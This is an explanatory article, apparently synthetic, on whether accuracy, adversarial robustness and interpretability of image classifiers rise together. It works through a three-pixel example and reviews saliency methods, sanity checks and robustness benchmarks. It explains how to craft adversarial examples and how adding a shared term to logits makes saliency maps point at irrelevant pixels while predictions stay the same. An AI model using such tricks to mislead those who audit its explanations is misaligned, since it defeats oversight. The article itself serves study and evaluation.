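# Accuracy, robustness and interpretability in neural networks: do they improve together?

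## The question, and the terms it needs

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Anyone relying on such a network will want to know how often the label is right (its accuracy), how hard it is to change the label by disturbing the input (its robustness), and how well people can understand why the network chose that label (its interpretability). People usually judge an image classifier's interpretability from a saliency map, an image that marks how much each region of the input influenced the prediction. Many researchers suspect that the three properties are linked, but they disagree about how. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to networks that handle text or other data.

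Suppose two neural networks each label about 90 photographs in 100 correctly, and both correctly label one particular photograph "dog". The first network's saliency map is a scatter of bright specks, as many on the grass as on the animal. The second network's map traces the muzzle, the ears and the line of the back. The second network might be harder to fool, or it might pick out dogs by the features people use, or its map might only be nicer to look at. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) includes similar maps, which are noisy for ordinary networks and readable for networks trained to resist disturbance. Unlike the imaginary pair, however, those networks differed in accuracy, because training for resistance had made the second kind somewhat less accurate.

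### A classifier with three pixels

Most of the definitions fit into an example small enough to check by hand. Its pictures have three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and its labels are "cat" and "dog". For each label the network computes a *class score*, or logit. Let the dog score be 0 for every picture, and let the cat score be

$$S(x) = 4x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 1.$$

A picture with brightnesses (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) has a cat score of 0.4. The *softmax* function turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This gives "cat" a probability of $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4}+e^{0})$, or about 60%. The network predicts the label with the highest probability, so it predicts "cat", which we assume is the true label. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, so a network that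 is right on nine out of ten such pictures has a clean accuracy of 90%.

The *input gradient* is the derivative of a class score with respect to each input value. For the cat score it is (4, −2, 1), so brightening the first pixel by a small amount raises the score by four times that amount, and brightening the second lowers it. Dropping the signs gives the simplest saliency map, (4, 2, 1). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear score like this one and extends the idea to deep networks. A deep network's score is not linear, so its gradient differs from picture to picture. Close to any one picture, though, a linear function approximates the score, and the weights of that function are the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes it. Other researchers differentiate the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes, which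 is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label. The term "input gradient" covers both derivatives.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. If the first pixel were black, $4x_1$ would add nothing to the cat score, yet the first pixel would still have the largest value on the map.

An attacker needs the same three numbers that make up the map. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. Darkening the first pixel, brightening the second and darkening the third, each by the full 0.1, gives the picture (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Its cat score is −0.3, the probability of "cat" falls to about 43%, and the label changes to "dog". The new picture is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has changed slightly in order to cause an error. Brightening all three pixels by 0.1 is a change of the same size, but it raises the cat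 score by 0.3 and doesn't change the label.

The attack lowered the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. With only three pixels, the change to each one has to be fairly large to do any harm. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 150,000 input values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in two main ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The cat picture's distance from the *decision boundary*, where the label flips, is 0.4/7 ≈ 0.057 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.4/√21 ≈ 0.087 in the $\ell_2$ norm. For real photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation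 with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, its full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs still labelled correctly under the worst perturbation that an attack finds within a stated size. If the attack flips five of the nine pictures that the small network labelled correctly, its robust accuracy at size 0.1 is 40%. For a linear score, the attack above is provably the worst possible. For a deep network, the standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of the same kind and moves the picture back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. This search can miss the worst perturbation, so the measured robust accuracy can overstate how well the network resists perturbations of that size. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences.

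*Adversarial robustness* is resistance to small input changes chosen to cause an error. It differs from robustness to corruption, such as blur or sensor noise, and from robustness to a change of data source, such as a new camera or hospital. A network can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Ways of training and ways of explaining

Research in this field often uses two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The version of ImageNet that Simonyan and colleagues used has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Guessing at random gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The permitted perturbations are small on both; on CIFAR-10, for instance, Tsipras and colleagues let each colour value change by at most 4 steps out of 255.

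*Standard training* adjusts a network's weights, $\theta$, to make the average loss small on the original examples. *Adversarial training* fits the network to worst-case perturbed versions of those examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

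The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible for an input $x$ with true label $y$. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the weights that keep this worst loss small on average. In the three-pixel example, the network would train on (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) with the label "cat". Changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation, so the attack has to start again at every training step, which makes the method slow. It is still one of the most successful defences, according to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026).

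An *input-gradient penalty* adds $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours networks whose loss changes very little when the input changes slightly. The method dates from 1992, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used it as a defence against adversarial attacks.

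*Randomized smoothing* works on top of a classifier that someone has already trained. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change under any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. Such a result is a guarantee, whereas a robust accuracy measured by attack records only what one attack failed to do.

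Raw input gradients tend to look noisy, and several explanation methods try to clean them up:

- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their saliency maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that the same averaging works with any gradient-based method.
- **Integrated gradients**, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, often a black image, to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
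- **Grad-CAM** uses the gradients that reach a network's last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position, to produce a coarse heat map of the regions that mattered for a class.

Integrated gradients also addresses a fault unrelated to noise. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2, which gives one half, and multiplies it by 2 to recover the full rise of 1.

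LIME and SHAP do not need gradients. LIME alters the input in many small ways, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which assigns each feature the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

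Ross and Doshi-Velez worried about the smoothing methods in particular. If a network's gradient is large on background pixels, the network really is sensitive to them, and smoothing them away may hide the weakness an attacker would use.

### The argument in four premises

A *feature* is any pattern in the input that helps predict the label, such as a pointed ear or a texture too faint for people to notice. The case for expecting accuracy, robustness and interpretability to improve together is as follows.

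1. An explanation shows which features a network relies on.
2. A more accurate network relies more on features that really determine the class, and so is harder to disturb.
3. A network that is hard to disturb has explanations people can recognise, and a network with recognisable explanations is hard to disturb.
4. The features that make a network more accurate are the ones people use.

The conclusion is that the three properties improve together, so a recognisable explanation is a sign of reliability. If so, the second network in the opening example would be the one to trust.

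The argument is attractive for a network that has learned what dogs look like, which should classify more photographs correctly, not be misled by stray specks, and produce a map that shows a dog. But a network can also use patterns that help it predict the label and that no person would call part of a dog. A *non-robust feature* predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse it. A network that gains accuracy from such features becomes easier to disturb, contrary to premise 2. A *shortcut*, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray, predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Shortcuts are a problem for premise 4. They also weaken the last step to reliability, because a map that highlights the marker is easy to recognise and is a reason to distrust the network.

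Premise 3 contains two claims, and neither follows from the other. Resistance to attack might make explanations readable even if training for readable explanations did nothing for resistance. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), treated even the first claim as still needing confirmation, describing robust networks as seemingly closer to human intuition.

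Ross and Doshi-Velez have reason to hold at least the third premise, since they suspected that progress on either interpretability or robustness would probably be progress on both. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) describes growing support for using interpretability to make networks robust. Tsipras and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The same expectation appears in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers. Nielsen and colleagues come closest to expecting no fixed relation, at least between how a map looks and how useful it is, because a map can look good without helping anyone interpret the prediction.

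These positions overlap. Tsipras and colleagues reject premise 2 and doubt premise 4, yet they think that robust networks have more readable gradients, and Nielsen and colleagues also see a strong link between robustness and explanations. Someone could consistently hold that robustness and interpretability improve together but that accuracy does not improve with them. Premise 1 is harder to give up, because if a saliency map does not show what the network relies on, a map that traces a dog is no evidence that the network used the dog.

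## What an explanation shows, and when it counts as good

According to premise 1, an explanation shows which features a network relies on. Researchers who call a network interpretable often mean something else. They may mean that its saliency maps resemble what a person would draw, that the maps hardly change when the photograph changes slightly, that the maps have few bright pixels, or that people can tell what the units inside the network respond to. An explanation can meet any of these criteria and still misrepresent which features the network relies on.

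### Five properties and their measures

*Human alignment* is agreement between what an explanation or an internal representation picks out and what people pick out. For a saliency map, it is usually measured by overlap. Volunteers mark the parts of a photograph that matter for its label, and the researcher keeps an equal number of the map's brightest pixels. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has 1,000 pixels and they share 600, the score is 600/1,400, or about 0.43. Instead of volunteers' marks, many researchers use a box that an annotator drew around the object. Boxes are cheaper, but they show only where the object is, not which parts of it people use.

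Other measures of human alignment don't use importance maps. For example, a researcher can show people three pictures, ask which is the odd one out, and check whether the network's internal representations give the same answer. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared measures of human alignment across 42 vision models. Similarity to human importance maps did not correlate significantly with any of the other measures. The study could have missed weak correlations, because it covered few models and used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, calling a network "human-aligned" means little without saying which measure was used.

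*Faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation and what the network relies on, whether or not the explanation looks sensible to people. Premise 1 requires this property. Researchers can't directly look up what a deep network relies on, so they change the input and observe the output. For a *deletion score*, they blank out pixels in order of importance, starting with the brightest on the map, and average the probability of the predicted class along the way. A low average is good, since removing what the network relies on should lower that probability quickly. For an *insertion score*, they start from a blank or blurred picture and restore the most important pixels first, and a high average is good.

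The three-pixel cat picture, with brightnesses (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and the saliency map (4, 2, 1), shows the calculation. Setting the pixels to black in the map's order takes the probability of "cat" from 0.60 to 0.17, then 0.31, then 0.27, and the average of the four values is 0.34. The reverse order gives 0.60, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.27, an average of 0.54, so the map's order does better because its average is lower. The probability rises whenever the second pixel goes black because brightness there counts against "cat". With a real photograph, the probability may fall because the half-blanked picture looks like nothing in the training data, rather than because the missing pixels mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, lists such unnatural inputs among the common causes of failure.

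*Explanation stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Researchers add noise to a photograph, or alter its contrast, and compare the explanation maps from before and after. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) compared them with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines the average, variance and covariance of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. They counted only changes that did not alter the prediction, and if they had flipped a photograph, they flipped its map back before comparing. A method that returned the same grey square for every photograph would score a perfect 1 on stability. They therefore also measured sensitivity, which is how much the map changes when the prediction does, and combined the two in a harmonic mean, on which the grey square scores 0. Grad-CAM scored best overall, although its maps varied too little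 on datasets of similar classes, such as species of bird.

*Sparsity* means that a few parts of the input carry nearly all the weight. A common measure is the share of gradient entries that are close to zero, for instance below 1% of the largest entry. The cut-off needs to be relative because the gradient of the loss is tiny everywhere when a network is very confident and correct. A fixed cut-off would class the map as sparse just because of that confidence.

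The *legibility of internal features* is how well people can tell what a unit inside the network responds to. In a typical test, people see several photographs that strongly activate a unit, then predict which of two new photographs, or which part of a single new photograph, will activate it. Guessing between two photographs is right 50% of the time.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often do badly on tests of legibility, because the same neuron may fire for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

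Two neurons can represent three features. Suppose "whisker", "wheel" and "leaf" have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A picture with only a wheel produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). Projecting these onto the three directions gives 1 for "wheel" and −0.5 for each of the others, and the next layer can discard the negative values. If a wheel and a leaf appear together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the projections for "wheel" and "leaf" are each 0.5, half of what each feature gives alone. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together. But someone who inspects one neuron at a time will be confused, because the second neuron goes up for wheels and down for leaves.

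A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that researchers train to recover such directions. It converts a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list of numbers $f$ and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = Df + c,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimize $\|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many entries of $f$ at once, so that only a few are active for any one picture. Each column of $D$ is then a candidate feature. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would have a list of three entries, with the whisker, wheel and leaf directions as the columns of $D$.

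This objective doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. A sparse list can consist of features that nobody can name, so someone still has to test each one for that.

### How the properties come apart

An edge detector is a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found its output strikingly similar to the maps of some popular saliency methods. Given a photograph of a dog against a plain wall, an edge detector would produce an outline that people recognise, that barely changes under slight noise and that leaves most of the picture dark. But the outline would not be at all faithful as an explanation of a network's prediction, because it doesn't depend on the network.

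Conversely, a faithful map can look wrong to people. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes a collection of photographs in which the pictures of horses carry a watermark. A network trained on them may recognise horses by the watermark alone. A good map would then highlight the watermark and ignore the horse, so its overlap with human marks would be close to zero.

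The three-pixel classifier's gradient is the same for every picture, so its map is perfectly stable, yet a small attack can change its label for the cat picture. An explanation can also be legible without being faithful. A unit that always fires on whiskers but has no effect on any class score is easy to understand, but it explains none of the network's predictions.

### Same predictions, different gradients

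The plain input gradient looks safer than an edge detector, because it comes directly from the network's own calculation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a logit can nevertheless be unrelated to the network's predictions. Their argument uses one property of softmax. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i$ multiplies every exponential by $e^{g(x)}$, and the factor cancels:

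$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same differentiable function $g$ to every logit $f_i$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, but it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. Because $g$ can be any differentiable function, the new gradient of a logit can be any vector at a given input.

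In the three-pixel classifier, let $g(x) = -4x_1 + 2x_2 + 9x_3$. Adding $g(x)$ to both scores changes the cat score from $4x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 1$ to $10x_3 - 1$ and the dog score from 0 to $g(x)$. The two versions compare as follows for the cat picture.

| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Dog score | 0 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "cat" | 60% | 60% |
| Gradient of the cat score | (4, −2, 1) | (0, 0, 10) |
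| Gradient of cat score minus dog score | (4, −2, 1) | (4, −2, 1) |
| Gradient of the loss | (−1.6, 0.8, −0.4) | (−1.6, 0.8, −0.4) |

The saliency map from the altered cat score puts all the weight on the third pixel, the one that matters least to the prediction. The last two rows do not change, because $g$ cancels out of them. In a difference between two logits it cancels by subtraction. The gradient of a log-probability is

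$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. The probabilities sum to 1, so $\nabla g$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The usual loss is the negative of such a log-probability, so its gradient escapes too, as does the gradient of the probability itself. The original map of the cat score was sound only because the dog score happened to be 0, which made the cat score equal to the difference between the two.

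Lerma and Lucas applied the same manipulation to VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. To every logit they added ten times the summed activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer. On the original network, a Grad-CAM map computed from the logit highlighted a soccer ball. On the altered network, it highlighted the top left corner instead, as did the map for the class "maze". Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not repair the altered network, because the loss does not depend on the added term.

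Training puts no direct limit on $g$, so the recognisable structure in ordinary networks' logit gradients is puzzling. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this hidden model more than the classification. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to improve the hidden model and one to worsen it. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the picture's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks trained to improve the hidden model did best on this test and had the most recognisable gradients, and the network trained to worsen it did worst on both.

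One of their results casts doubt on the test itself. They used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the input of a single ordinary network, and the gradients of the two improved networks scored better than that network's own. A test of faithfulness ought to favour the network's own gradients. This one may give a high score to any map that distinguishes the object from the background, whichever network the map comes from.

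Gradients of the loss have weaknesses too. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapidly oscillating term can change them drastically. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative with respect to $x_1$ by as much as 10. Unlike the logit shift, this does alter the network's output, though by a negligible amount. Some evidence also favours logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods and integration methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits than probabilities, while methods like Grad-CAM did better with probabilities. This result comes from the particular networks in the benchmark, and the logit shift shows that it is not guaranteed to hold for others.

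Changing the input encoding can similarly distort explanations from methods that multiply the gradient by the input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks with identical outputs, one reading pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks had the same gradients but different values for gradient times input. For the cat picture, gradient times input gives (2, −0.8, 0.2) in the first encoding and (−2, 1.2, −0.8) in the second, so every sign flips even though the picture and the prediction are the same. Integrated gradients has the same fault if its baseline is the number zero in both encodings, but avoids it if the baseline is a black image in both.

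### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test to detect saliency methods that behave like edge detectors. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage. A map that describes what the network learned should change as random weights replace the learned ones. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

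The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so those methods passed. *Guided backpropagation*, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, produced maps that hardly changed even when all the weights were random. It had been popular because its maps look clean, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that it had also done well on other measures. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once. The outline came from the photograph, because integrated gradients multiplies by the input.

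Many researchers took these results to rule out guided backpropagation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of pictures had contributed to the result. A picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only one digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one might both highlight it. They built pictures that contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. It also highlighted the relevant half of paired ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. These maps therefore depend on the network, at least enough to find the right object. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that passing the test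 is not enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

The result of a randomization test can also depend on how the maps are compared. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and uses rank correlation, citing a criticism from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives the randomization. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), rank correlation was the score that stayed high. After the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only about 0.5, so the method fails the test by rank correlation but arguably passes it by SSIM.

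Researchers still run the test, for instance in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which found moderate to high changes for all the methods it tried. A clear failure is still informative, because a map that is the same for a trained network and a random one cannot describe what training achieved. But passing rules out very little, since a method that generated random noise, using the weights only as the seed, would pass easily.

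### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when a method is faithful, its explanation describes only one model, and another model with the same accuracy may have a different explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens, mostly on tabular data rather than images. The study covers 24 datasets from areas such as medicine, credit and criminal justice. On each, the author trained four tree-based models and one linear model, logistic regression, with three random seeds. Mean accuracies ranged from 79% for logistic regression to 83% for the best tree-based model, so the models were only roughly equal in accuracy.

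The study covered only the cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed. Spearman's rank correlation measured how closely each pair of models agreed on the order of the features, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The mean was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear model. For a high-risk prediction on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the main reason was prior convictions in one tree model and age in logistic regression.

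The SHAP values of tree models and linear models can differ for a good reason. In a linear model with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the SHAP value of that feature is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, whatever the values of the other features. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree model can give education more credit for people with long experience, while a linear model gives it the same credit for everyone with the same education.

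The size of the gap is less certain. Thackshanaramana relies most on a controlled comparison in which two runs of XGBoost, a tree method, agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.37. But the two XGBoost runs differed only in their random seed, which XGBoost may not use at its default settings, so the comparison may have been between two copies of the same model. Thackshanaramana also computed SHAP values with one algorithm for trees and another for the linear model, which could account for part of the difference. On five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when LIME replaced SHAP.

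A smaller comparison in the same study is more informative about neural networks. Pairs of neural networks had a mean correlation of only 0.55, and 34.4% of the pairs had a correlation below 0.5. So two networks of the same kind can agree on a prediction but differ considerably in the features behind it. A preliminary run on MNIST gave a similar rate of disagreement, 32.2%, though without the same controls.

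Different explanations of different models can all be correct. Disagreement between explanations of a single model is more worrying, and also common. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the methods measure different things, because each makes its own assumption about what counts as an absent feature or which reference input to use. In the three-pixel example, the plain gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contribution compared with a black picture, so the two can differ and both be right.

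### Reading a saliency map

A gradient map of a probability, or of a difference between logits, reliably shows only how sensitive that output is to very small changes in a given photograph. If such a map traces the dog's muzzle and ears, very small changes there affect the prediction more than equally small changes to the grass.

The map does not show whether the network responds to the shape of the muzzle or to the texture of the fur inside it, since either would make the same pixels bright. A dark region may still matter if its effect on the output has already levelled off. Researchers can test whether the network relies on the muzzle by covering it, preferably with something that looks natural, and checking whether the label changes. The map also cannot show that the muzzle is what makes a photograph one of a dog, because another network might reach the same accuracy by relying on something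 else.

Premise 1 therefore holds only for some methods and outputs, and mostly for small changes to the input. Many comparisons between standard and robust networks judge gradients by eye or by their overlap with the object, so they measure human alignment. If the gradients are of the loss or of a probability, a cleaner map is evidence that the robust network is sensitive to different pixels. The cleaner map may be no more faithful than the standard network's, because a noisy map can accurately describe a network that is sensitive to noise.

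## Does higher accuracy make a network harder to fool?

Premise 2, that a more accurate network is harder to disturb, holds better for some disturbances than for others. Accuracy predicts performance well on photographs from a new source, less well on images degraded by blur or fog, and hardly at all on images with perturbations computed to cause an error.

### Photographs from a new source

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. A gain on the old test set usually came with a slightly larger gain on the new one.

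Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet networks and 213 test conditions. For natural shifts, in which the photographs are new but nobody has altered them, accuracy on the original test set again predicted accuracy on the new data closely. They therefore defined *effective robustness* as the part of a network's performance that this trend does not predict:

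$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new data that is typical of networks with the same accuracy on the old. Most networks had an effective robustness near zero, including many whose designers had trained them to withstand blur and noise. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images.

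*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same trend in satellite images and wildlife camera photos. The trend did not hold for some corruptions of CIFAR-10 or for tissue slides from different hospitals. On the slides, networks with similar accuracy on hospitals seen in training differed widely in accuracy on a new hospital.

CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet, is the best-known case of high effective robustness. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects in unusual positions and rooms, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* (Fang,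 Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the advantage to the variety of the training images rather than to the captions.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many of the benchmarks that show this trend never make a shortcut misleading. If the new hospital's X-rays carry the same kind of marker as the old hospital's, a network that uses the marker does well on both. The trend supports the practical half of premise 2, since the more accurate network is usually the better choice for new data of a similar kind. It gives much less support to the claim that the more accurate network relies on the features that determine the class.

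### Blur, noise and fog

The link between accuracy and robustness is weaker when images are corrupted. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists each network's accuracy on clean and corrupted images. In May 2026, its tables showed a standard ResNet-50 scoring 76.7% on clean ImageNet images and 39.5% on corrupted ones. A ResNet-50 with noise and altered images mixed into its training had nearly the same clean accuracy, 76.9%, but scored 53.3% on corrupted images, almost 14 points higher. A third ResNet-50, trained only on pictures repainted in the style of other images, scored 60.1% on clean images but about the same as the standard network on corrupted ones, at 39.9%.

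Clean accuracy is still some guide to accuracy on corrupted images. The most accurate network in that table, a transformer with 81.4% on clean images, also did best on corrupted ones, with 67.6%, and the least accurate, the 2012 network AlexNet, did worst.

A network that resists one disturbance can be weak against another. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with the heaviest fog. The standard network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training does help on average across all kinds of corruption. One adversarially trained network scored 76.8% on corrupted images against the standard network's 73.5%, even though its clean accuracy was more than nine points lower.

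### Larger vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Larger versions usually answer more questions correctly, so comparing sizes offers another test of premise 2. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, compared several sizes of three model families. They made mild changes, such as blur and noise, to photographs of 1,000 celebrities, and also had an image generator repaint the photographs in new styles that kept the layout. Repainting did much more harm than the mild changes, which did little, as the scores for Google's Gemma 3 models show.

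| Score (%) | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a face, original | 24.8 | 55.4 | 78.2 |
| Matching a face, repainted | 25.7 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| Locating eyes, nose and mouth, original | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Locating eyes, nose and mouth, repainted | 61.9 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Anvekar and colleagues conclude that robustness does not rise steadily with size, and call the 12-billion-parameter model more brittle than the 4-billion-parameter one. The matching task is poor evidence for this. The smallest model was already guessing among the four choices on the original faces, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose, while the larger models scored higher on both original and repainted faces.

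The locating task is harder to dismiss, because all three model sizes began near 100% and the largest fell furthest. But the task supplies the correct boxes for the original photograph and asks for the matching boxes on the repainted one. Since repainting keeps the layout, a model could score well by copying the boxes it was given. The smaller models may have copied more, which would make them look more robust than they are.

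Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, tested models on unusual but mostly real scenes that suggest a wrong count, such as six bottles in a package printed with "24". They asked each question once plainly and once with a hint, such as an instruction to ignore printed numbers. From the 4-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 19.4% on the plain questions and from 22.9% to 32.7% with the hint. The larger model was fooled less often, but the hint helped it more, raising its accuracy by about 13 points, compared with about 9 for the smaller model.

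Zhang and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a sign that scale improves what a model can do faster than its choice of what to count. The most accurate model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 43.1% of the plain questions correctly and gave the decoy number on 40.2%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark kept only questions that three strong models had all failed. Neither study used perturbations computed to fool a particular model, so the results concern shifts and misleading scenes rather than adversarial robustness.

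### Standard networks under attack

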